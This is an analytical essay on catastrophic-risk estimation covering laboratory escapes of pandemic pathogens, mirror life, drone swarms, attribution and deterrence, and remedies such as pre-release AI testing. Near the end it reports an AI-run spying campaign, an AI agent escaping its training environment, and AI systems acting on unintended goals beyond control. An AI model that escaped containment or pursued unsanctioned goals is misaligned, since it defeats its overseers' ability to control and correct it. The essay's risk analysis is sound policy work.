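Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, here the number of laboratories multiplied by the years they operated. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, could not find an official worldwide count of laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. They estimated that there were several thousand, of which 1,362 were in the United States in 2008. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous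 organisms must report accidents, and between 2004 and 2010 they reported 11 infections, none of which killed anyone or spread further. Four of the 11 happened at level 3. Dividing those four by 2,044 laboratory-years gives a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, but that total includes laboratories at other levels. If only half of the laboratory-years were at level 3, the rate was 0.4%, and if laboratories also reported only half of their infections, it was 0.8%.

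### The best-documented releases

A few releases reached people outside the laboratory, and some killed them:

| Release | Deaths | How firmly the cause is established |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, worldwide, from 1977 | Often put at about 700,000 | Disputed |
| Smallpox, Birmingham, UK, 1978 | 1 | The source was a university laboratory, but the route is uncertain |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | At least 66 | Firmly: a military facility released it |
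| SARS, Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, 2003–2004 | 1 | Firmly: laboratory workers caught it |

Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military was responsible, and two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the outbreak ended by itself. SARS spreads between people, and the Beijing escape infected nine before health authorities contained it.

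The 1977 influenza is the only entry that passes the threshold of 100,000 deaths. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Since influenza normally changes every year, somebody had most likely kept it in a freezer. It might have escaped from a laboratory or from a vaccine trial that went wrong. The virologist Ron Fouchier points out that researchers at the time tested live strains on people, and that nobody knows what happened.

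The origin of COVID-19, which killed millions, is disputed. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information that China had not provided.

Counting catastrophes directly therefore doesn't give a useful estimate. If the 1977 epidemic was the only human-caused one with over 100,000 deaths in about 50 years, the rate is 2% a year, and if COVID-19 was another, it is 4%. If neither was human-caused, the count is zero, but the annual probability could still be as high as about 6%, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for something that has not happened in $n$ years is about $3/n$. None of the organisms in the table is known to have been engineered, either. Researchers have to build an estimate for engineered viruses from smaller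 events that do have a record.

### One infection, multiplied up to a pandemic

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for new experiments that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more harmful or more transmissible. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered a rough calculation of the risk from such influenza research. Expected deaths per laboratory-year are

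$$E = p \times s \times d$$

where $p$ is the chance that a worker catches the virus, $s$ is the chance that this infection spreads around the world, and $d$ is the number of deaths if it does.

For $p$, Lipsitch and Inglesby used the US figure of 0.2%. For $s$, they used 5% to 60%, from simple models of how an outbreak grows or dies out. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. For $d$, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The upper figure is roughly the death rate among known human cases of H5N1 bird flu. With a world population of about 7 billion at the time of the estimate, these inputs give between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. The published range starts at 2 million, which looks like a mistake, because their minimum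 expected toll of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year only fits a figure near 17 million.

They also calculated $p$ from a second source, three infections in 634,500 hours of level 3 work at a US government institute. This gives a $p$ of about 1% for each person working full-time for a year, which raises the estimated risk of a pandemic to between 0.05% and 0.6% per worker-year.

Fouchier ran one of the laboratories in question, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, where researchers studied how influenza spreads between ferrets. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, followed the same chain and concluded that a facility used by ten people would cause an infection that spreads less than once in 33 billion years. That is more than twice the age of the universe. Per worker-year, the two results differ by a factor of about two billion, which breaks down like this:

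| What Fouchier assumed | Factor by which it lowers the risk |
|---|---|
| A different infection rate, based on viruses only and on everyone with permission to enter | 700 |
| Better equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine leaves an exposed worker with at most one contact | 100 |
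| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well between people | 2 |

Only the vaccine and drug figures in the third and fourth rows are based on measured effectiveness. Fouchier acknowledged that the size of the safety gain from equipment and training was unknown, and called a factor of ten conservative.

The 700 comes from the choice of records. None of the 11 reported US infections was viral, so Fouchier put the rate at less than one in 70,000 person-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected that some people with permission to enter the laboratories spend very little time inside. They also applied the rule about events that have not happened yet, by which no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3/2,044, or 0.15%, only slightly below their original 0.2%. Laboratory workers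 in Singapore, Taiwan, China, Russia and the UK had also caught viruses at high-security facilities.

They called the factor of ten and the quarantine factor arbitrary. The 0.2% came partly from workers who had vaccines and prompt treatment, so subtracting those benefits counted them twice. They thought vaccines and drugs together would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times.

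A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied the safeguards as if each would fail independently. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, neither helps in that case, and the chance of spread can't fall much below a tenth of the original 5% to 60%, however well the safeguards work in the other nine. That alone makes the chance of spread about 2,000 times what Fouchier calculated. Unnoticed exposures are plausible. In three incidents that became public in 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention moved dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they believed it was harmless, and the people who received it had no reason to take precautions.

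Anyone using an estimate as low as once in 33 billion years also has to allow for a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Someone who is 99% sure that Fouchier is right, and gives a 1% chance to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, should expect a pandemic about once in a million laboratory-years. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that Fouchier is wrong.

Fouchier has a good case that the best laboratories are safer than average. His staff handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets, and a decade of such studies had produced no recorded infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should give some credit for this. But it does less to lower the estimate of worldwide risk, which depends mostly on the worst laboratories. The claim that ferret-adapted viruses would spread poorly between people conflicts with the purpose of the research, which was to learn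 which viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if only one in four of the viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall to a quarter, but health officials using the results to identify threats would be wrong three times out of four.

Lipsitch and Inglesby were campaigning for the pause and Fouchier's own research was at stake, so a third estimate is useful. The US government commissioned one from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports the result as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in this kind of research in the United States causes a pandemic. If a quarter of the work happens there, as that paper assumes, the worldwide figure is 0.008% to 0.4%. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a count of 14 laboratories doing the relevant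 bird flu work as of 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, those laboratories together would have a 0.14% to 1.4% chance of causing a pandemic each year. The two worldwide ranges overlap, and Fouchier's figure is far outside both.

*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), written by two of Gryphon's staff, later called for basic research into laboratory safety. That seems right, since most of the gap between the 2014 and 2015 estimates is about how often people make mistakes and how well safeguards work, and researchers could study both without handling a dangerous virus.

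Comparing these figures with estimates for attacks also requires comparing the assumed death tolls. The GovAI baseline for attacks is 0.15% a year, about the same as the lower figure for 14 laboratories. But the GovAI model caps deaths at 10 million per epidemic, while Lipsitch and Inglesby assume at least 17 million. Expected deaths would therefore be much higher for accidents, entirely because of different assumptions about how deadly the virus is.

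### Mirror life, a hazard with no record

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form for its DNA and the same form for nearly all its proteins. Mirror life would be built entirely from the opposite forms. It does not exist, so we can't calculate an accident rate by dividing the number of infections by the years of laboratory work.

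In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. Several had worked towards creating mirror life. They argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to stop a mirror bacterium in people, animals or plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail. If the bacterium could also find enough food, it could spread through the environment and nobody could remove it. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence of safety. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist and co-author, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that it could be devastating if mirror bacteria "unintentionally got out of control".

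People usually develop safety rules by learning from accidents. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that this can't work for mirror life, because the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. They expect few reliable warning signs before then. Little also seems to be lost by not creating mirror organisms. Mirror molecules are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror organism.

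Some scientists doubt that the danger is so great. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that the evidence for immune evasion is weak. Short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Perrin expects mirror organisms to be far less virulent than natural drug-resistant microbes. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), workshop proceedings published by the National Academies, records one participant saying that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism.

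The overall risk depends heavily on how deadly an escaped mirror bacterium would be. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that someone builds one within 30 years, a 25% chance that it then escapes, and a 50% chance that an escaped one kills more than a million people. The overall risk is then 2.5%. A reader who finds Perrin persuasive might lower the 50% to 1%, which would reduce the overall risk to 0.05%. Researchers can narrow the gap between these estimates without making anything dangerous, by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for such work.

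Perrin's objections are a good reason to doubt the worst scenarios, but a weaker reason to build a mirror bacterium. Even a 0.05% chance of a million deaths is 500 expected deaths, and the main benefit is available by other means. The case for a ban is weaker if it also covers research on mirror molecules, which has real benefits and poses little danger. Much of the current debate is about how much research a ban should cover. At a Geneva panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to the organisation, preferred clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global rules. The same account notes that public science agencies funded the early research, while more recent warnings are associated with philanthropies linked to existential-risk groups. This raises a fair question about who sets the agenda, but it does not affect whether an immune system can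 recognise a mirror bacterium.

As of 2026, no group is known to be building a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which the research organisation RAND published in November, estimates that scientists might be able to build one in 10 to 30 years. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, and called for a global forum to define red lines. Proposals for a moratorium and for using the Biological Weapons Convention are still under discussion, so restraint is mostly voluntary.

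### What AI might change

The main reason to think AI raises the risk of an accident is that laboratories will probably do more experiments if it speeds up research as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. At a constant accident rate, more experiments mean more accidents. AI could also shorten the 10 to 30 years before mirror life becomes possible, though perhaps not by much, because some of the remaining obstacles are physical. And it could help untrained people do work they would otherwise have given up on. The GovAI model covers only attacks, so it leaves out the risk that these people infect themselves by mistake.

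There is very little evidence on the risk of an accident with an engineered organism. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of human-caused epidemics combine accidents with attacks, so they don't show how much of the expected increase would come from accidents. The Active Site trial measured whether novices finished their tasks, so estimating a rate of accidents would require a different study.

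AI could also make laboratories safer, for example by catching a skipped step before it causes an incident. Procedural errors were involved in 69.3% of the incidents in the 2000–2021 records. If AI doubled the amount of risky work but prevented half of the incidents involving such errors, the total number of incidents would rise by about 30% instead of doubling.

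## Small weapons: how much harm they could do and whether the attacker could be traced

The worry about small weapons began with nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", a passage quoted at the start of Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*. Three years later the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed 11 risks, including that weapons could become "small, cheap, powerful, and very numerous", according to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003). A portable factory would build the weapons molecule by molecule. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* argues that countries able to make everything they need at home would have less reason to stay on good terms with their trading partners, and could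 cheaply stockpile huge numbers of weapons.

The worry about small weapons requires only that someone can make a great many of them for very little money. Some of this writing also discusses the more exotic possibility of "grey goo", meaning tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world, but the worry about small weapons doesn't depend on it.

Nobody has built a factory capable of atomically precise manufacturing. Snodin (2021), in *Nanotechnology*, concluded that the products of today's nanotechnology research are not a global catastrophic risk, although a mature version of the technology could enable highly destructive weapons. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* quotes Snodin's guesses of a 20% to 70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at all and a 4% to 5% chance that it arrives by 2040. If, purely for illustration, its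 arrival brought a one in ten chance of an attack with a million deaths by that date, the overall chance of such an attack by 2040 would be 0.4% to 0.5%.

Researchers had other reasons to turn away from the subject. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether or when anyone could develop the technology. 80,000 Hours adds that the technology receives little funding and that warning signs would very likely appear first, so people could wait and act later. A 2008 survey of risk researchers still included a separate question on nanotechnology weapons. Automated research might bring the technology much sooner, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, but in that case the weapons would be one consequence of a jump in AI.

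Drones, by contrast, already existed. In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which tiny autonomous drones hunt down politicians and students. Russell writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that many of his AI colleagues thought the film's sales pitch was real, while the Russian ambassador at a UN meeting dismissed the film as science fiction and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Earlier that year a Turkish company had announced the Kargu, a small drone which it advertised as able to attack autonomously.

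### Why harm could grow with the number of weapons

A piloted drone occupies one person for as long as it flies, so a group with a hundred pilots can fly about a hundred drones at once. Autonomous weapons remove that limit. Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, argues that a small terrorist group could deploy only a few piloted weapons but a very large number of autonomous ones. He expects small numbers of home-made drones, piloted or not, to raise the death toll of an atrocity from the tens to the hundreds. He thinks large swarms could cause tens of thousands of casualties, and eventually millions.

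Russell calls this property scalability. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he compares it to the way a search engine answers billions of queries by adding computers instead of staff. He adds that a war fought with such weapons could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without anyone crossing an obvious line. Even a single nuclear explosion would clearly cross one.

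Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and weapons of mass destruction, reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 article for the Modern War Institute. He argues that a large enough swarm can exceed any casualty threshold used to define mass destruction. To show how quickly swarms can grow, he cites the chip company Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. Those flights are good evidence that coordination is getting easier, but they used centrally controlled display drones, so they reveal little about what a swarm could do in a defended city.

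Kallenborn told the Future of Life Institute that the US Naval Postgraduate School had done early modelling of a million drones operating together. Military demonstrations have been smaller. He said India displayed a swarm of 75 drones at an army parade, and he doubted how much they coordinated with one another.

Russell and Kallenborn disagree about how well the weapons could choose their targets. Russell worries that an attacker could use them to single out an ethnic or religious group. Kallenborn worries that they could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and that drones which share information would also share their mistakes. Suppose each of 10,000 military drones has a 0.1% chance of misidentifying its target. If the errors are independent, the swarm will make about ten. If one error spreads to every drone, the average is still ten, but there will usually be no errors, and one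 time in a thousand there will be a massacre in which all 10,000 drones misidentify their targets.

An attacker who doesn't care whom the weapons kill doesn't need to solve this problem. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* (Choussat, 2026) relies mainly on this assumption to conclude that today's drones are already capable enough for attackers willing to kill indiscriminately. Russell had similarly told the journalists Harter and Whittell years earlier that no significant advances in AI were needed. If they are right, it would be a mistake to wait for a technical breakthrough as a warning sign. But their conclusion is about what the technology can do, not whether anyone could assemble and use it on a catastrophic scale.

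A drone does its harm once, so killing more people takes more drones, and somebody has to buy, store and launch all of them. An infectious organism spreads without further effort from whoever released it. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, the announcement of a talk by Kallenborn, compares swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons, but not to contagious biological weapons. A swarm might kill more than 100,000 people, but killing a hundred million would take something like a thousand times the effort, whereas an epidemic could reach that number from the same initial release.

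### Objections and replies

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has been the film's most prominent critic. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called it effective propaganda that fails as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found questionable at best: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

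The film's defenders answered the point about mass production with the example of the Switchblade, a small American attack drone that was already being mass-produced. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, reproduces this part of their reply. The example shows that governments will buy such weapons in quantity, but not that they will buy them to massacre civilians, which is what Scharre had doubted.

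The two sides disagreed less about this than they seemed to. Russell told Breaking Defense, a military news site, in 2019 that a working prototype was already possible and that the barrier was mass production. The war in Ukraine has since lowered that barrier a good deal. Russia and Ukraine have deployed millions of drones, though most have needed a pilot, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Scharre's doubt about production is therefore less convincing now, though his doubt about purpose mostly still holds.

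Scharre's argument about defences has held up best of all the parts of his case. He told Breaking Defense that small drones are vulnerable to jamming, nets, other drones and ordinary bullets, and that investment in countermeasures would grow with the threat. Kallenborn accepts that defences could greatly change the result, and says states might hang nets everywhere if such weapons became common. Ukraine has hung nets over some roads near the front.

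Russell also expects countermeasures, but in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* he doubts they would be enough against the largest swarms. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, calls defending cities a hard research problem, partly because nobody can spread secret military equipment across a city or put it in the back of police cars. An army can concentrate its defences around a base, but a city has far more people to protect and usually no defences in place. Scharre's argument is therefore weakest for a surprise first attack and stronger for later ones.

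Another objection is that armies want weapons that can distinguish combatants from civilians, since a commander gains little from killing bystanders. The American and British delegations at the UN have argued that autonomy could protect civilians by making attacks faster and more precise. Russell replies in *Issues in Science and Technology* that this assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If other parties use them more often, or against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even though each weapon is more accurate.

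Kallenborn writes for the Modern War Institute that some states may refuse to build such swarms, but that others have been willing to kill civilians in large numbers, as in the firebombing of Dresden and the Syrian government's chemical attacks. In a study for the US Air Force, however, he concluded that drone swarms might be effective at causing mass casualties but would probably make a poor strategic deterrent. That removes one of the main reasons states have had for building weapons of mass destruction. Russell makes a related appeal to self-interest, recalling that President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that a cheap weapon of mass killing would reduce American security.

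Scharre later wrote in a response (CNAS, 2018) that the disagreement had as much to do with politics and human institutions as with engineering. That seems right, so a claim like Choussat's can settle only part of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that within a decade there is a 30% chance that some state mass-produces cheap autonomous weapons suited to killing people, a 5% chance that someone then turns them on a civilian population in very large numbers, and a 10% chance that such an attack kills more than 100,000 people despite the defences. The risk is 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.15% for the decade. This calculation already assumes that the technology works, so proof that it does would not change the result. Good defences could cut the last factor to 1% and the total to 0.015%. The 5% is a judgment about motive, which is as hard to measure here as it is for biological attacks.

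### What drones have done so far

Ukraine provides by far the largest record of drone casualties. Commanders there attribute up to 70% or 80% of casualties to drones, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Most of those casualties are soldiers. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Those deaths are about 0.4% of the 100,000-death threshold, after more than three years of war between two states that mass-produce drones. The toll has risen since, but five times as many deaths would still be only 2% of the threshold.

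The civilian figure could understate the danger, since most pilots were aiming at soldiers. The southern city of Kherson and the area around it are a better guide to what happens when pilots target civilians. A UN commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians there with short-range drones for more than ten months, killing almost 150 people, and judged the killings to be crimes against humanity. A determined state thus killed about 15 people a month this way. Russell would point out that each drone needed a pilot, a limit that autonomy removes. Kherson is therefore good evidence about piloted drones and the willingness to use them on civilians, but much weaker evidence about autonomous swarms.

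If we count soldiers, drones may already have killed more than 100,000 people in this war, since Western estimates put military deaths on both sides in the hundreds of thousands. But those killings took years, large numbers of pilots and the industries of two countries. The feared case is a single attack by a hidden enemy that kills a similar number of people, and nothing like that is on record.

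Non-state groups have used drones for about a decade, usually a few at a time. ISIS used small drones as flying bombs. Somebody tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two exploding drones in 2018, and the prime minister of Iraq survived a drone attack in 2021. The attack closest to a swarm was in January 2018, when Syrian rebels sent ten crude drones at a Russian air base. Other accounts say 13, apparently counting three that flew at a naval base the same night. Russia claimed to have defeated the drones, while a rebel movement claimed to have destroyed an expensive air-defence launcher. Kallenborn thinks both had good reason to lie.

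In October 2023, one of the deadliest drone attacks struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The health ministry counted 89 dead and a monitoring group counted more than 120. This fits Russell's expectation that small numbers of drones would push the death tolls of atrocities from two figures towards three, but it is still only about a thousandth of the threshold.

Autonomy is rarer in these records than the debate might suggest. Campaigners most often cite Libya in 2020, where, according to a UN report, Kargu drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters. Russell treats this as an autonomous attack, but the UN's wording does not make clear whether a person chose the targets.

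Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, predicted that non-state groups would carry out more drone attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, but thought they were unlikely ever to reach a scale that would justify calling their drones weapons of mass destruction. Both predictions have held so far. The lack of a catastrophic attack is only weak evidence for the second, because eight years without one are statistically compatible with any annual risk up to about 30%. The size of the attacks that did happen is better evidence, since a group building towards a mass attack would probably carry out some medium-sized ones first.

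*A Plague of Locusts?* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2023) is the most systematic study of the threat from terrorists. It draws on research into terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, airpower and unconventional weapons to assess the threat based on what groups want and what they can do. The paper describes its assessment as preliminary. It offers a framework for judging which groups might be drawn to using many drones, not a numerical model like the one GovAI built for biological attacks. Any annual probability given for a drone catastrophe relies more on judgment than one for either of the other routes.

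### Why deterrence depends on attribution

Retaliation deters an attack only if the attacker expects somebody to identify the culprit. Let $G$ be what an attacker hopes to gain, $C$ the cost of being punished, and $q$ the attacker's own estimate of the chance of identification and punishment. The attack looks worthwhile if the gain exceeds the expected punishment, so the threat deters when

$$q > \frac{G}{C}$$

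A government that would lose 20 times as much from retaliation as it stood to gain from an attack should hold back if it sees even a 5% chance of exposure. Attribution therefore doesn't have to be reliable to deter states, which have a lot to lose. It does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, because they may have less to lose from retaliation than they hope to gain, in which case even certain exposure wouldn't deter them.

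The number of possible culprits matters as well as the quality of the evidence. Suppose investigators start with $N$ equally likely suspects, and then find evidence that is $k$ times as likely if one particular suspect is guilty as if any of the others is. The probability that this suspect did it is

$$\frac{k}{k+N-1}$$

If $k$ is 50 and only five countries could have carried out the attack, the probability is 93%. Kallenborn cites a count of 95 countries with military drones. With 95 suspects, the same evidence gives 35%, and few governments would go to war on a probability that low. The spread of a weapon therefore weakens deterrence even if forensic science does not get worse. The same applies to biology, where the GovAI model has AI raising the number of people able to make a suitable virus elevenfold. Investigators would then need evidence about 11 times as strong to be equally sure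 who did it.

Russell told Harter and Whittell that swarms would be "unattributable", and *Slaughterbots* shows a series of atrocities that nobody can trace. This is more an assertion than a finding, and there is some reason to doubt it for the largest attacks. If harm grows only with the number of weapons, a catastrophic attack needs a large supply of them. Fewer organisations could obtain that many, and more people would know about it, so an attack with a hundred thousand drones would be much harder to deny than an assassination with one.

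### What investigators have learned from real cases

The public record contains no catastrophic attack by any of the three routes, but smaller events show how long attribution can take:

| Event | What investigators or governments established | What stayed in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Drone attack on a US base in Jordan, 2024 | The US blamed Iran-backed militias and struck back within a week | Iran denied any part in it |
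| Drone and missile attack on Saudi oil plants, 2019 | The US blamed Iran within a day, and the UN traced the weapons to Iran nine months later | Yemen's Houthis claimed the attack and Iran denied it |
| Drone attack in Homs, 2023 | Syria's army blamed unnamed terrorist groups | Nobody claimed it |
| Deliberate food poisoning in Oregon, 1984 | Officials learned after about a year that it was an attack | Nothing important |
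| Anthrax letters, 2001 | The FBI named a government scientist nearly seven years later | Whether the evidence was strong enough |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | The US and UK blamed Russia's military after about eight months | Russia denied it |
| Spying campaign run largely by AI, 2025 | Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-backed group about two months after noticing it | Chinese officials rejected the accusation |

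A drone attack is immediately recognizable as an attack. Investigators have wreckage, parts with a sales history and often a rough idea of where the drones came from. In the Saudi case, this evidence identified the country that made the weapons but not who launched them. Iran supplied the Houthis, so either could have launched an Iranian-made weapon. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States responded with open strikes on Iran. In Jordan, by contrast, the militias had claimed attacks on US bases that same day, and President Biden needed little further evidence to blame them.

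Investigators of an epidemic first have to work out whether it was an attack. An outbreak can be natural, accidental or deliberate, and the early cases may look the same. In Oregon, members of a religious commune made 751 people ill, and health officials initially suspected that food workers had been careless. They learned that the poisoning was deliberate only after the commune's leader publicly accused some of his own followers. The Soviet account of the outbreak at Sverdlovsk stood for 13 years. The origins of the 1977 influenza and COVID-19 are still unresolved, even though scientists have the complete genetic sequences of both viruses.

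A genetic sequence can sometimes show what an organism is related to, and perhaps that somebody altered it, but identifying the attacker is harder. In the anthrax case, the FBI matched the powder to a flask at a US Army laboratory, but its suspect killed himself before any trial. The National Academies concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the powder came from. Investigators in that case had a domestic crime scene, a known organism and vast resources. They would have much less to work with if an epidemic began abroad, in a country unwilling to cooperate.

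Uncertainty about the source of an outbreak affects deterrence. A state might release an engineered virus in the hope that everyone would think it natural, and a state that had an accident might face retaliation for an attack it never made. The risk of retaliation gives governments a reason to hide accidents, as the Soviet Union did, which makes every later outbreak harder to interpret.

Attacks run by AI fall somewhere in between, and a private company may hold the best evidence. Anthropic reported that its model did 80% to 90% of the work in the 2025 spying campaign, which had about 30 targets. The company could see its users' instructions, a kind of record that investigators of a virus almost never have. Anthropic's cases of possible biological weapons work came from the same kind of record. But outsiders usually have to trust a company's conclusions. Governments were able to attribute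 NotPetya, a damaging cyberattack, before such records existed, though slowly.

If an AI system causes harm by acting on goals that nobody gave it, investigators might trace the harm to a particular model and developer without finding anyone who intended it. Opinio Juris' *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) describes a similar "accountability gap" for autonomous weapons, since nobody can hold a machine liable. According to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology, defenders of such weapons reply that the people who launch them are still guilty of a crime or criminal negligence. This reply works when someone launches a weapon, but it is less convincing when a developer ran ordinary tests and the system did something unexpected. Fear of punishment could still make developers more careful beforehand, but retaliation has no obvious target once the system is out of everyone's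 control.

On this evidence, a large engineered epidemic would probably be harder to trace than an attack with small weapons, because investigators might never agree that anyone had caused it. The evidence from drone cases is mixed. When attribution did not lead to a response, as in Saudi Arabia, this was partly because of doubts about the evidence, but governments also had to decide whether they wanted a war.

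### Whether terrorists could end humanity

The greatest harm from small weapons might come from the reaction to them. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) note in *Existential Terrorism* that terrorists could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation with even a crude assassination, if it set off a war between great powers. They add that a nuclear-armed state might attack a rival it wrongly blamed for someone else's violence. Such chains of events require little skill, but they depend on an existing crisis and on leaders reacting in particular ways.

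The authors don't list drones among the weapons that could end humanity directly. Of the weapons that exist, they consider only those based on biotechnology even plausibly within terrorists' own reach, because organisms, unlike drones, copy themselves. They put the immediate risk from self-replicating nanorobots at zero because nobody has made one. That risk may remain zero, since some scientists doubt that such machines are possible.

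They think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will want to destroy everyone. But an attack on that scale would be much harder for an individual than for a group, and a group's members would have to share the aim. Few ideologies call for the death of all their own followers, and the groups that came closest, such as Aum Shinrikyo, had ambitions far beyond their abilities.

Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded in August 2023 that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, though it is not impossible, and that advances such as AI could considerably lower the barriers. AI has advanced a great deal since then. Their conclusion also does not rule out very large attacks. By their definition, a terrorist nuclear explosion in New York or a swarm that killed 100,000 people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

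## How far each risk can be reduced

A large risk deserves extra effort only if the effort would lower it. An assessor can ask the same five questions about any remedy. How many actors have to cooperate? Can anyone check whether they comply? Does the remedy interfere with legitimate uses, giving people a reason to weaken it? Will it work before the danger arrives? Has anyone measured its effect?

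The answers feed into a rough estimate of how far a remedy lowers a risk:

$$\Delta R = R \times s \times e \times w$$

A remedy lowers a risk by $R \times s \times e \times w$, where $R$ is the risk without the remedy, $s$ is the share of that risk coming from people or organisations the remedy reaches, $e$ is the fraction of that share it prevents, and $w$ is the probability that it is working in time. Suppose a route has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this decade. A new rule reaches the sources of 60% of that risk, prevents half of what it reaches, and has a 70% chance of being in force soon enough. The rule then lowers the risk by 0.21 percentage points. Because the factors multiply, one small factor can make the reduction small even when the others are large. For example, a safeguard that never fails removes at most a tenth of the risk if the developers who adopt it account for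 only a tenth.

### Testing AI models and setting thresholds

Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, so capability jumps look unusually easy to govern. The obvious remedy is to test each model before release, and AISI's hacking tests and METR's work at Anthropic show that outsiders can do this and learn something important. But a test reduces the risk only if someone acts on the result, and testing before release can't prevent harm from what the company has already done with the model internally.

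*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes addressing the second problem with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI progress.

Companies sometimes stop after a warning. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment used to train it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the pause put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. But the pause followed an incident, and the next incident might involve something harder to contain.

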